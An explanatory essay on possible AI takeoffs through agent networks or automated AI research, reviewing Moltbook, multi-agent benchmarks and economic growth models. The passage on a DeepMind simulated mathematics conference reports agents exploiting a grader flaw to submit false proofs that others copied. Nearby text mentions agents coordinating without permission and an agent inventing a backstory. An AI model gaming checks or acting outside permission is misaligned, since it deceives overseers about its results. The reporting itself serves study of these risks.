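A defender of the argument can answer that people did much more than talk. They planted crops, built instruments and gave up ideas that failed. Agents that only exchange messages have no similar way to find out that a tip is wrong, so they may pass it on anyway. This answer is good for engineering or medicine but weaker for mathematics, where a careful reader can find a mistake in a proof just by reading it. Talk alone could therefore add to what agents know in some fields. Turning that knowledge into a better AI system would still require action, because someone would have to write the code and run it.

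Moltbook offers little sign of agents teaching each other. Alexander's best example involved AI-Noon, an agent that reminded its owner of Islamic prayer times and had started commenting as a Muslim jurist. Another agent, eudaemon_0, picked up from AI-Noon the distinction between *ikhlas* and *riya*, roughly sincerity and showing off, but then brought it up everywhere, obsessively. Alexander suspected that a messaging app had put AI-Noon's words permanently into eudaemon_0's context.

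Alexander also found a post in which an agent thanked another for a new way of working, and at first he took it as a real case of learning. The agent claimed that it "used to spend weeks" debating the right design for a program. No agent at the time could work on such a problem for weeks, and OpenClaw agents had existed for only a few weeks, so he concluded that it was making the story up.

### Can talk have effects elsewhere?

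Alexander proposed a test for whether Moltbook mattered outside Moltbook. If agents there founded a religion that forbade using tools on the Sabbath, would a programmer who had sent an agent as a joke find that it refused to work one day a week? After several days of reading, he concluded "not too real yet". Agents founded religions, political movements and businesses, then mostly forgot about them. One agent announced a strike for 1 March and attracted two other volunteers.

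He blamed this on how long the agents could stay on task. Many ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person four hours. That is long enough to write a manifesto but not to spend a month organising. Alexander expected the limit to rise quickly, so his verdict applies to the agents of early 2026 and would need rechecking for later ones.

Even then, the agents had some outside effects. At least one apparently earned a dollar in cryptocurrency by reviewing a product and posting about it. An Indonesian owner reported that his agent had met another Indonesian's agent and made an introduction, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*. Li mentions a cryptocurrency that rose 1,800% on excitement about the site. The agents didn't need any tools for that, because people read the posts and spent their own money.

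None of these effects was growing in the way a takeoff requires, but they show that the argument depends on the words "by itself". When an agent reads a tip, runs a command and changes a file, it is acting as well as talking, so the premise about conversation no longer covers it. For example, the agent with the Android phone was talking when it posted about the phone, but it could also tap, type and open any app. Kantrowitz thought this ability to act separated Moltbook from a lot of AIs shouting at each other. The argument therefore refutes the claim that the posts were a takeoff, but it doesn't establish what the agents who wrote them might do.

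### How much conversation there was

The largest study of the site suggests that its agents didn't even talk to each other very much. Zerhoudi and colleagues, at the University of Passau in Germany, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. About 60% of posts received no comment. Where a post did get one, the first typically arrived within 55 seconds, but in 91.4% of those threads the original author never commented. (The paper's summary gives this as a share of authors, though the count behind it is of threads.)

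The researchers also looked at who commented on whom. They counted a link when agent A commented on agent B's post, and called it reciprocal if B had also commented on a post by A. Only 3.3% of links were reciprocal. They compare this with 30–60% in online communities of people and 22% on Twitter, although the Twitter figure is for accounts that follow each other, and following takes less effort than commenting.

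The team used a language model trained on human debates to check whether comments engaged with what they were answering. The model classified 64.6% of cases as having no argumentative connection, 34.2% as some form of support, and 0.01% as disagreement. The team doesn't know how well a model trained on human argument handles text written by agents. The near absence of disagreement is odd enough that a sample would be worth checking by hand.

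These averages also combine very different kinds of account. The three most active accounts produced 2.2 million posts and comments, more than a quarter of everything collected. About two-fifths of all posts were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens, which were unlikely to start a discussion. Less active agents showed somewhat more reasoning in their comments, so the typical agent may have conversed better than the typical comment suggests.

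Instructions explain much of the rest. Until about 1 March, the checklist that agents followed on each visit had no step for looking at replies to their own posts. Every example of how to post used the community called "general", and 63% of posts went there. A new checklist then made answering replies the top priority and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%, but the share of threads in which the author took part hardly changed, from 13.1% to 12.7%. The researchers had only four days of data after the change, too few to tell whether authors would have started returning to their threads. They attribute the authors' absence to the instructions in one part of their paper and to the underlying models in another.

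More fundamentally, the agents had no shared task. Their instructions told them to look at the feed and perhaps join in, and Zerhoudi and colleagues describe them as lacking genuine goals or persistent memory. Such an agent gains nothing by persuading another agent or correcting its mistakes. The study covers only public posts and comments, not private messages or what the agents did on their owners' computers.

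This makes Moltbook a poor test of the argument that talk is not enough, since a site with hardly any sustained conversation can't show what sustained conversation would achieve. Agents with a job to do might be quite different. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article pointed to Gas Town, in which the programmer Steve Yegge arranged a group of Claude Code agents like the staff of a software company. Those agents' messages are meant to produce working programs, so their owner can run them to find out whether the talking helped.

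## The view that networks of agents could produce a takeoff

Alex Tabarrok looked at the same Moltbook posts as the sceptics but thought they were the start of something much larger. He argued in Marginal Revolution that human intelligence exploded over the last several hundred years because people "got smarter as a network", not because individuals got much smarter. He thinks machine intelligence is developing in the same way, but much faster. Hanson made a similar point about human progress in 1998.

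Karpathy defended his excitement mostly by pointing to the trend. In remarks reported by Fortune, he pointed out that no network of agents had reached this scale before, and that the agents were growing in both number and ability. If he is right, a forum full of spam in February 2026 is weak evidence about a forum with better agents and a hundred times as many of them. But an argument from this trend needs measurements of whether a group can do more than its members could separately, and whether that advantage grows with the group.

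### Intelligence as something groups have

The fullest historical case comes from Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a short essay in *Science*. They think the idea of a single machine bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. In their account, each earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new kind of group, not better brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language then let each generation start from what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions that outlived their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to understand the economy, because the accounting system as a whole could do things he couldn't.

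Unlike a scribe, an agent with a hard problem can make copies of itself, give each copy a part of the problem and combine the results. Any copy that gets stuck can do the same. Evans and colleagues imagine billions of people working with hundreds of billions of agents, and want researchers to put as much effort into the rules and roles of agent institutions as into the agents themselves.

They also offer some evidence from single models. When models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason through a hard problem, the text they produce often resembles a debate, with one voice proposing and another objecting or checking. Encouraging this kind of text made the models more accurate, and training that rewarded only correct answers made it more common.

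This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but it is weaker evidence for networks, because if one model can hold the whole debate by itself, it is less clear why anyone needs a hundred. The debating also increased because something outside the conversation marked the answers right or wrong.

The essay is more convincing about the form of a takeoff than about its speed. Language and writing took thousands of years to have their effects, and the essay's statement that the intelligence explosion "is already here" doesn't fit any definition that sets a timescale. Tabarrok's "only much faster" needs a separate justification, presumably the speed at which agents communicate and copy.

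### A general intelligence made of parts

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), comes closer to describing a sudden change. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task that people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as one model from one company. The paper's "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that AGI might first appear in a group of agents that pass each task to whichever member has the right skill or tool, even though no single agent is generally intelligent.

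They argue partly on economic grounds that the strongest model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and software that routes work between them. Agents also have some advantages over a company's staff. They can exchange messages very quickly, they may all be copies of one model, and a coordinating agent can deal with every other agent directly instead of through layers of managers.

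The transition could be gradual, as agents pick up skills and learn to find each other. It could also be abrupt, if somebody introduces a better program for dividing up tasks among existing agents. Such a program is the closest thing the network view has to a mechanism for a fast takeoff. Training a stronger model is slow, but a developer could release a better coordinating program in an afternoon, and every agent connected to it would be part of a more capable system the same day. The size of the jump would depend on how much of today's agents' ability goes unused for lack of coordination, which nobody knows.

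Tomašev and colleagues worry that people might not notice a patchwork AGI emerging, because it has no release date before which a company could test it, as it can a single model. The researchers suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. A network that includes people would still count as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if agents set the goals and hire humans only for narrow expert jobs or physical errands.

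### How a group might gain ability

**Division of labour** is the most familiar mechanism. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, one agent searches for a company's filings, another extracts the figures and a third runs calculations on them, while a coordinator hands out the work and writes the report. The coordinator can hand out the work using only messages, but the search and the calculations need tools, without which the agents could only guess. Talk might be enough when the problem requires no outside information, as when several agents each take one case of a mathematical proof. Even then, the group has an advantage over a lone agent, because each member's context holds only its own part of the job.

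The *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) combines specialist agents with a strict outside check. One agent manages a store of mathematical knowledge, another writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and a third writes them in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The system solved ten open problems in two months, with feedback from human mathematicians.

Agents can also **check each other's work**, and they can do this through talk alone when a mistake is visible in the text. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, a single agent left out something it had already established, while groups with a coordinator did so in 8.3%. Self-contradictions also fell, from at least 12.3% to 9.1%. Agents that never read each other's output showed no such improvement.

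Other mistakes can only be caught by a test outside the conversation. If the checkers are copies of one model, they probably miss many of the same mistakes, so ten of them agreeing is weaker evidence than ten people agreeing.

**Shared memory** looked like Moltbook's most promising feature but achieved the least. Agents can keep and read a common record through text alone, but the record fills up with spam and invented anecdotes if nobody tests it. A forum can be very different when it has a task and a way to check results. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes one such forum, EinsteinArena, which opened in March 2026 with a set of unsolved mathematical problems. Each problem has a discussion board, a public leaderboard and a program that scores proposed solutions. Agents can download the best solutions and start from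 them.

One of the problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In ordinary space the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions nobody knows the maximum, and the best arrangement found so far had contained 593 spheres. An agent on the site posted a promising arrangement of 594 that still had tiny overlaps. Another agent, called KawaiiCorgi, started from that arrangement and replaced the scoring formula with one that was easier to optimise, which shrank the overlaps almost to nothing. It then noticed that the numbers describing the arrangement were very close to simple whole numbers, and rounding them gave an exact solution. The researchers had agents extend this to 604.

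By May 2026 the site had 11 new records, which vary a lot in importance. Some improve on the old record only in the sixth or seventh decimal place. The largest numerical improvement came on a problem for which, according to the paper, people already knew much better solutions than the earlier AI systems had found. The result on 11-dimensional spheres is more impressive, because the record had stood at 582 for about 40 years before a recent burst of progress. It is hard to say how much the forum contributed, since one agent with the same total computing time might have achieved the same results.

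Copying a skill to every agent at once has no good human equivalent. Apprentices learn a trade one at a time, over years. An agent can write down a procedure, and any other agent that loads the file can follow it a moment later. The Moltbook agent that controlled its owner's phone tried to share its skill this way by ending its post with a link to a setup guide. But the skill depended on software its owner had installed, so an agent without that software could have learned the procedure but not carried it out.

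Written procedures also help only agents that are already good enough to carry them out. Every copy can share a new underlying ability only after a training run has produced new weights. Copying spreads bad skills as easily as good ones.

### Groups against single agents

A group of ten agents will often beat one agent simply because it does ten times as much thinking. A fair comparison has to give both sides the same computing budget, and Kim and colleagues set out to do this with 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with identical prompts and tools, and compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

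- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their answers together.
- In a centralised group, a coordinator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- Members of a decentralised group debate as equals.
- A hybrid group has a coordinator but also lets members message each other.

The results depended heavily on the task. The changes below are relative, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as 80.8%.

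| Task | Single agent's score | Best group's score | Change, best group | Change, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

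Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another goes through official filings at the same time. In the Minecraft tasks, by contrast, each step depended on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the crafting grid and made the wall. A group gave one agent the recipe, had another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and left the only part that mattered, the crafting, to a third.

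Across all the tasks, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but that average means little because a different choice of tasks would have changed it. The comparison between kinds of group is more informative. Independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time, decentralised groups 47.7% and single agents 46.6%. So talking helped agents that had split up the work, but mostly it only made up for what they had lost by splitting it. The independent groups were also a weak baseline, because the program that joined their answers didn't take a vote or pick the best one.

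Kim and colleagues infer from their data that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If this rule is right, it weakens the network view, because better models would gain less from working together on any given task. The rule correctly described 94% of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks. But it failed on the office tasks, where a single agent scored 62.9% and a debating group did slightly better. The term for the rule in the statistical model also lost significance once the analysis allowed for correlation between results on the same benchmark. The 45% figure is best treated as a rule of thumb. In any case, there will be harder tasks on which the best single agent still fails.

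Larger groups ran into a cost that grew faster than they did. The number of turns that agents took rose roughly in line with this formula, where *n* is the number of agents:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling the size of a group therefore about triples the number of turns. A single agent needed about 7 turns, and the formula predicts 69 for six agents and 157 for ten. As a group grows on a fixed budget, each agent can soon do very little thinking. When the researchers varied the group size from one to nine, groups running the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and debating groups running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

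There are two reasons not to read too much into this. Each attempt had an average budget of only 4,800 tokens of reasoning, far fewer than a single helper in Anthropic's research system may use. When agents have to share so few tokens, each message they send will naturally hurt the group's performance. Companies have also replaced all nine models with much stronger ones.

The comparison may also have favoured the groups in one respect. The paper states that every arrangement had the same token budget, but reports that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralised groups, though their success rates were almost the same. These claims can't both be true, and if the groups used more tokens, they had an advantage over the single agents.

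The study is also relevant to the patchwork hypothesis, which relies on agents being different from each other. In a small trial on web searches, mixing stronger and weaker models or models from different companies made centralised groups 12.6 percentage points worse than groups made only of the strong model. Mixing improved debating groups by 2 points. These were general-purpose models, and a patchwork of specialised ones might do better.

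### Two larger groups

Outside controlled experiments, groups of agents have grown far beyond nine. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found an unusual system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Its biologists had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the agents searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported that after a 21-hour search they picked 3,500, which Anthropic then narrowed to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

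Nobody knows what the new system does, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing", while Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results were preliminary.

Credit for the discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared key findings with Claude while using it for their work. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on that information. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It accepts that earlier researchers had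 identified the enzyme, and claims credit only for the pattern beside it. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic used Mestre's work. If it did, the search would be very weak evidence of what agents can discover.

Even on Anthropic's account, the gain came mainly from the number of agents. If all 950 agents worked for the full 21 hours, one agent at the same pace would have needed more than two years. That time saving matters a great deal in an argument about speed. But a single agent made the crucial observation, and a search like this can succeed with very little conversation between agents.

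Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which the agents did talk to each other. The researchers simulated a mathematics conference of 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave them 71 problems to prove in Lean, ranging from easy exercises to open questions. The agents had a public noticeboard, private messages and a library that stored every proof the automatic grader accepted. The researchers told them that proofs must be genuine and that any attempt to get round the checks would earn no credit.

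In the first 57 minutes the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader that let false proofs through. According to tbreak, the grader checked that a submission compiled and contained no banned words, but not that it proved the theorem. The false proofs went into the library, where other agents found them while looking for ideas and copied the trick. Within another 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

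The skill that spread through shared memory at machine speed was worthless. Some of the agents that copied it hesitated at first, but changed their minds when they saw false proofs accepted without penalty, or when cheating agents kept taking problems that they themselves were still working on honestly. 14% of the agents cheated, and another 24% refused and objected by warning others, reporting the flaw or going on strike. The remaining 62% never noticed, which suggests that a shared library doesn't reach every agent at once.

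The objectors had found the cheating by reading and discussing, so checking through talk worked. Their objections changed nothing, because they couldn't remove a false proof or reopen a problem, and nobody was watching the channel for complaints. The researchers saw the same split between cheats and objectors in repeated runs, according to tbreak. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* rightly calls the work a case study, not a benchmark. The study doesn't show whether 100 agents proved more theorems than one agent could have with the same computing time.

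Agents seem to work together when it helps them with a task. Clark reports that in 2026 researchers found several cases of agents coordinating without anyone's permission.

### Whether groups keep gaining as they grow

Adding agents speeds up progress as long as there are spare chips to run them on. Once all the chips are in use, a bigger network can progress faster only if it gets more out of each chip. The test for the network view is therefore whether groups keep getting more done as they grow, using the same total amount of computing.

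*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes judging agents in much this way, by performance per unit of resources as the group grows. It draws on studies of companies, which often become more efficient as they grow and then less so. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar turning point when groups of agents built web applications. Each agent used fewer tokens as the group grew to about eight agents, then more as coordination took up more of the work. A larger group could still be worth the extra tokens if it produced something better.

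A decisive experiment would give the same total budget to one agent, to many agents with no contact, and to many agents with a shared record and a reliable checker. For a fair comparison, the checker would also choose the best answer from the agents working separately. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with ten, a hundred and a thousand agents, raising the budget each time so that every agent had enough tokens. If the connected agents' lead kept widening, Tabarrok would have strong evidence that networks can drive a takeoff. If it levelled off at about eight agents, networks would be little more than a useful way to organise work. Kim and colleagues' comparisons stop at nine agents, about a hundredth of the number in Anthropic's search.

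## The view that work inside data centres is enough

People improve AI software by working on computers, and better software gets more out of each chip even if larger groups of agents do not. Some forecasters therefore think that agents could bring about a takeoff by working only inside data centres.

In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) quote a short version of the argument. On this view, robotics may take longer to work out, and society may be slow to let AI into medicine or law, but automating AI research is "enough" because the automated researchers could then solve the remaining problems themselves.

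The view depends on AI research being mostly work that can be done on a computer. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* lists tasks such as finding optimisations in complicated software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces, and says that much of this work is software engineering. Unlike a chemist, who needs a laboratory, an AI researcher mostly needs a terminal and permission to use the chips.

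Forecasters call the result a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone while the stock of chips stays fixed. "Software" here covers algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the harness around a model. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes this as one of three possible feedback loops. The other two involve the design and manufacture of chips, so they also need industry.

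### The loop, step by step

Text collected from the web contains many copies of the same pages, and a model that trains on all of them wastes some of its computing time. Human researchers found this out some years ago, but an agent could have done each part of the work:

1. **Propose an idea.** The agent looks through the training data, notices the repetition and suggests removing it.
2. **Write the code.** It writes a program that finds and deletes duplicates, and tests the program on a sample.
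3. **Run the experiment.** It trains two small models, one on the original text and one on the cleaned text, with the same number of chips.
4. **Read the result.** It compares the models' mistakes on text that neither has seen, and repeats the test at a larger size to check that the gain wasn't luck.
5. **Train the next model.** The company uses the cleaned data in its next full training run. Agents running on the new model then look for the next improvement.

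The agent can do most of this as fast as it can write, but the experiment and the final training run occupy chips for hours, weeks or months. A full run could therefore limit the speed of the whole loop, unless the company used some of its gains to shorten runs.

For example, Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve found better algorithms that cut the training time of a language model by 1% (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). It would take 69 gains of that size to halve the training time. Whether agents could find such gains faster and faster depends on how quickly the good ideas run out.

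### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

Most of the forecasts use a model of research that economists developed to explain growth. Let *S* be the quality of AI software and *R* the amount of research effort. Then:

growth rate of *S* = constant × *R*^*a* × *S*^(−*b*)

The exponent *a* measures how much extra progress comes from extra research. It is usually below 1, because people or agents who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as the software gets better, since some improvements, such as removing duplicates from a dataset, can be made only once.

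When people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies hire, but when AI does it, better software provides more research effort on the same chips, so *R* grows in proportion to *S*. Substituting *S* for *R* makes the growth rate proportional to *S*^(*a* − *b*), so each doubling of *S* takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if *a*/*b* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, even though AI does all the research.

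Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| *a* | *b* | *a*/*b* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 times as long | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 times as long | 21 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold in every case, so a ratio below 1 doesn't mean that progress stops. But those doublings take three years in the accelerating case and ten years in the slowing case.

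Taken literally, the accelerating case also implies infinitely good software after about 46 months, because the ever-shorter doublings add up to a finite time. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) avoid this impossible result by letting *a*/*b* fall as software approaches a limit. To estimate the limit, they start from the human brain, which performs roughly 10²⁴ operations during a lifetime of learning. They assume that the first AI able to do all AI research will take 10²⁸ operations to train, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a ten-thousandfold gain. They then allow for further gains because the brain is itself inefficient, since even an expert in machine learning spends much of life learning other things. They estimate a total possible gain of between a million and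 10¹⁶, and admit that guesswork played a large part in this range.

### Estimates of the ratio

Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of *a*/*b* is 1.2. They started from computer vision, which has the best data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, had found that each doubling in the number of researchers came with about 1.4 doublings in training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden then changed this figure five times:

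- up to 2.8, because more efficient training also allows a company to train a more capable model
- up to 4, for improvements made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning
- down to 3, because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing
- down to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get ever-larger computers on which to find new kinds of algorithm
- down to 1.2, because returns will probably worsen as software nears its limits.

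Each adjustment is reasonable but rests on judgement, and the result is so close to 1 that changing one adjustment could reverse the conclusion. The researchers give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

The third adjustment is the most disputed. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the ratio from OpenAI's growth. They estimated that since late 2022, software efficiency had doubled about 1.6 times a year, spending on computing 1.9 times and staff numbers 1.2 times. They guessed that computing makes up about two-thirds of the research input, so the input as a whole doubled about 1.7 times a year. The ratio of software doublings to input doublings is therefore about 0.96.

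But if the chips stay fixed, only the other third of the input can grow, and the ratio falls to about 0.3. The same cut brings all of Ho and Whitfill's other estimates below 1, including several that started above it. Davidson and Houlden reduced their figure by only a quarter at this step. If they had divided it by three and kept their other adjustments, their final estimate would have been about 0.5, which implies that the explosion fizzles out.

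Another problem with using a single number for software quality is that it assumes many weak researchers are equal to one good one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead models research as many tasks, only some of which AI can do.

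In that model, an explosion needs two kinds of progress at once. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the remaining tasks. Capability gains let AI take over more of those tasks, but without efficiency gains the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Progress can accelerate even if AI never takes over every task, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

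Capability progress and efficiency progress each have their own ratio, with a threshold of 1. Tadepalli estimates the ratio at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion followed in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the speed of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements of it would do the most to settle the question. The 49% may be too high, because the model includes the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training.

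Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the threshold in terms a company could measure. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Acceleration can sustain itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9%, though they think it is rising.

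This contradicts the higher estimates less than it seems to. Cunningham and colleagues describe companies in which people still do much of the research, while Davidson and Houlden ask what happens after AI has taken over all of it. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself today but become strong enough later.

### How fast an explosion might be

The ratio shows whether progress would speed up, but not its initial speed. Davidson and Houlden imagine that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but progress would speed up by much less, because the copies would duplicate work and wait for experiments. Five surveyed AI researchers gave answers that imply roughly a tenfold speed-up in software progress when asked about it directly, and 28-fold when asked about separate sources of improvement.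 Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2-fold to 32-fold for the speed-up, with 8-fold in the middle.

They then ran simulations with the stock of chips held constant:

| Amount of AI progress, at recent rates | Chance that it happens within a year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

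Roughly three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If AI that already matches professional researchers improved by the same amount, it would be well beyond them.

The initial speed-up matters more to these results than the word "explosion" suggests. Davidson and Houlden assume that better software accounts for half of recent AI progress and additional chips for the other half. A steady eightfold speed-up in software would therefore produce four years of overall progress in one year, even without further acceleration. With their middle values, the acceleration would be gentle at first, with each doubling taking about 97% as long as the last. So even if *a*/*b* were slightly below 1, the first year could still bring several years of progress. The ratio matters more for whether that pace continues.

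*AI 2027* reached a similar speed by another method. Its technical supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), predicted about a year between a "superhuman coder" and superintelligence, with wide margins of error and assuming no increase in training compute. A superhuman coder matches a company's best engineer at any programming task, but is much faster and cheaper. The method starts with an estimate of how long people would need, without help from AI, to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that can do all AI research. A supporter of the scenario, writing on the newsletter Interconnects, suggested perhaps five years. *AI 2027* expected superhuman coders to make research about five times as fast, which would shorten five years to one, or less if the speed-up grows along the way.

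Davidson and Houlden's own model gives about a 20% chance of a faster explosion than this. Their comparison also relied on a rough guess about how much better a superhuman researcher is than an ordinary one.

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the model behind *AI 2027*. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before that point. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, objects that the new model depends too heavily on assumptions about how the length of tasks AI can complete will grow. Changing one of these assumptions moves the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids that assumption, but it forecasts only when automation will arrive, not how fast progress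 will be afterwards.

Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues consider software made of two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. Suppose each part accounts for half the compute needed to train a model. If agents cut one part's compute a hundredfold, the total falls to 50.5% of the original, and even a perfect version of that part could save only another 0.5% of the original. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall, unless the agents learned to improve the other part too.

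### The objection that experiments need chips

In machine learning, researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they test it, which takes chips. A company with a million brilliant agents but no more chips than before would soon have far more ideas than it could test. It could waste fewer chips by running its experiments more carefully, but once it had stopped wasting them, it would have little left to gain. The easy ideas would run out, each new one would take more testing, and progress would slow.

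Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, a shortage of either input limits research. Extra agents help at first, but research has a maximum speed that no number of agents can exceed.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out that speed for a simple case in which labour and chips have equal weight. The maximum is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times today's pace:

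| σ | Maximum speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | About 4 times |
| 0.71 | About 6 times |
| 0.83 | About 30 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | No maximum |

Small differences in σ have large consequences. Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that put σ at about 0.7, and argued that a similar figure for AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Whitfill and Wu find in their model that when σ is below 1, software can explode only if new ideas become easier to find so quickly that human researchers would have caused an explosion by themselves. They consider this fairly implausible.

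They also made the first serious attempt to measure σ in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing per researcher, that suggests computing can replace researchers. On this basis Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, well above the level needed for an explosion to be possible.

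Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, measuring computing by how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run. These experiments take far more computing than they used to because the largest models have grown so much. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

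So the same data support opposite answers, and they are too limited to show which is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much computing as its final training runs.

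An error in the ratio would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this is a bigger problem for the second estimate, where a constant ratio means that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

### Replies to the objection

Forethought's main reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Agents would then increase the supply of experiments as well as ideas. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that these experiments grow as the models do.

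Forethought has good historical evidence against the idea that large experiments are indispensable. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of large experiments those chips can run has fallen over the past ten years. Progress in algorithms hasn't slowed correspondingly. This is weaker evidence for a software explosion, because companies were adding chips throughout those years, and in an explosion the number of chips would stay fixed.

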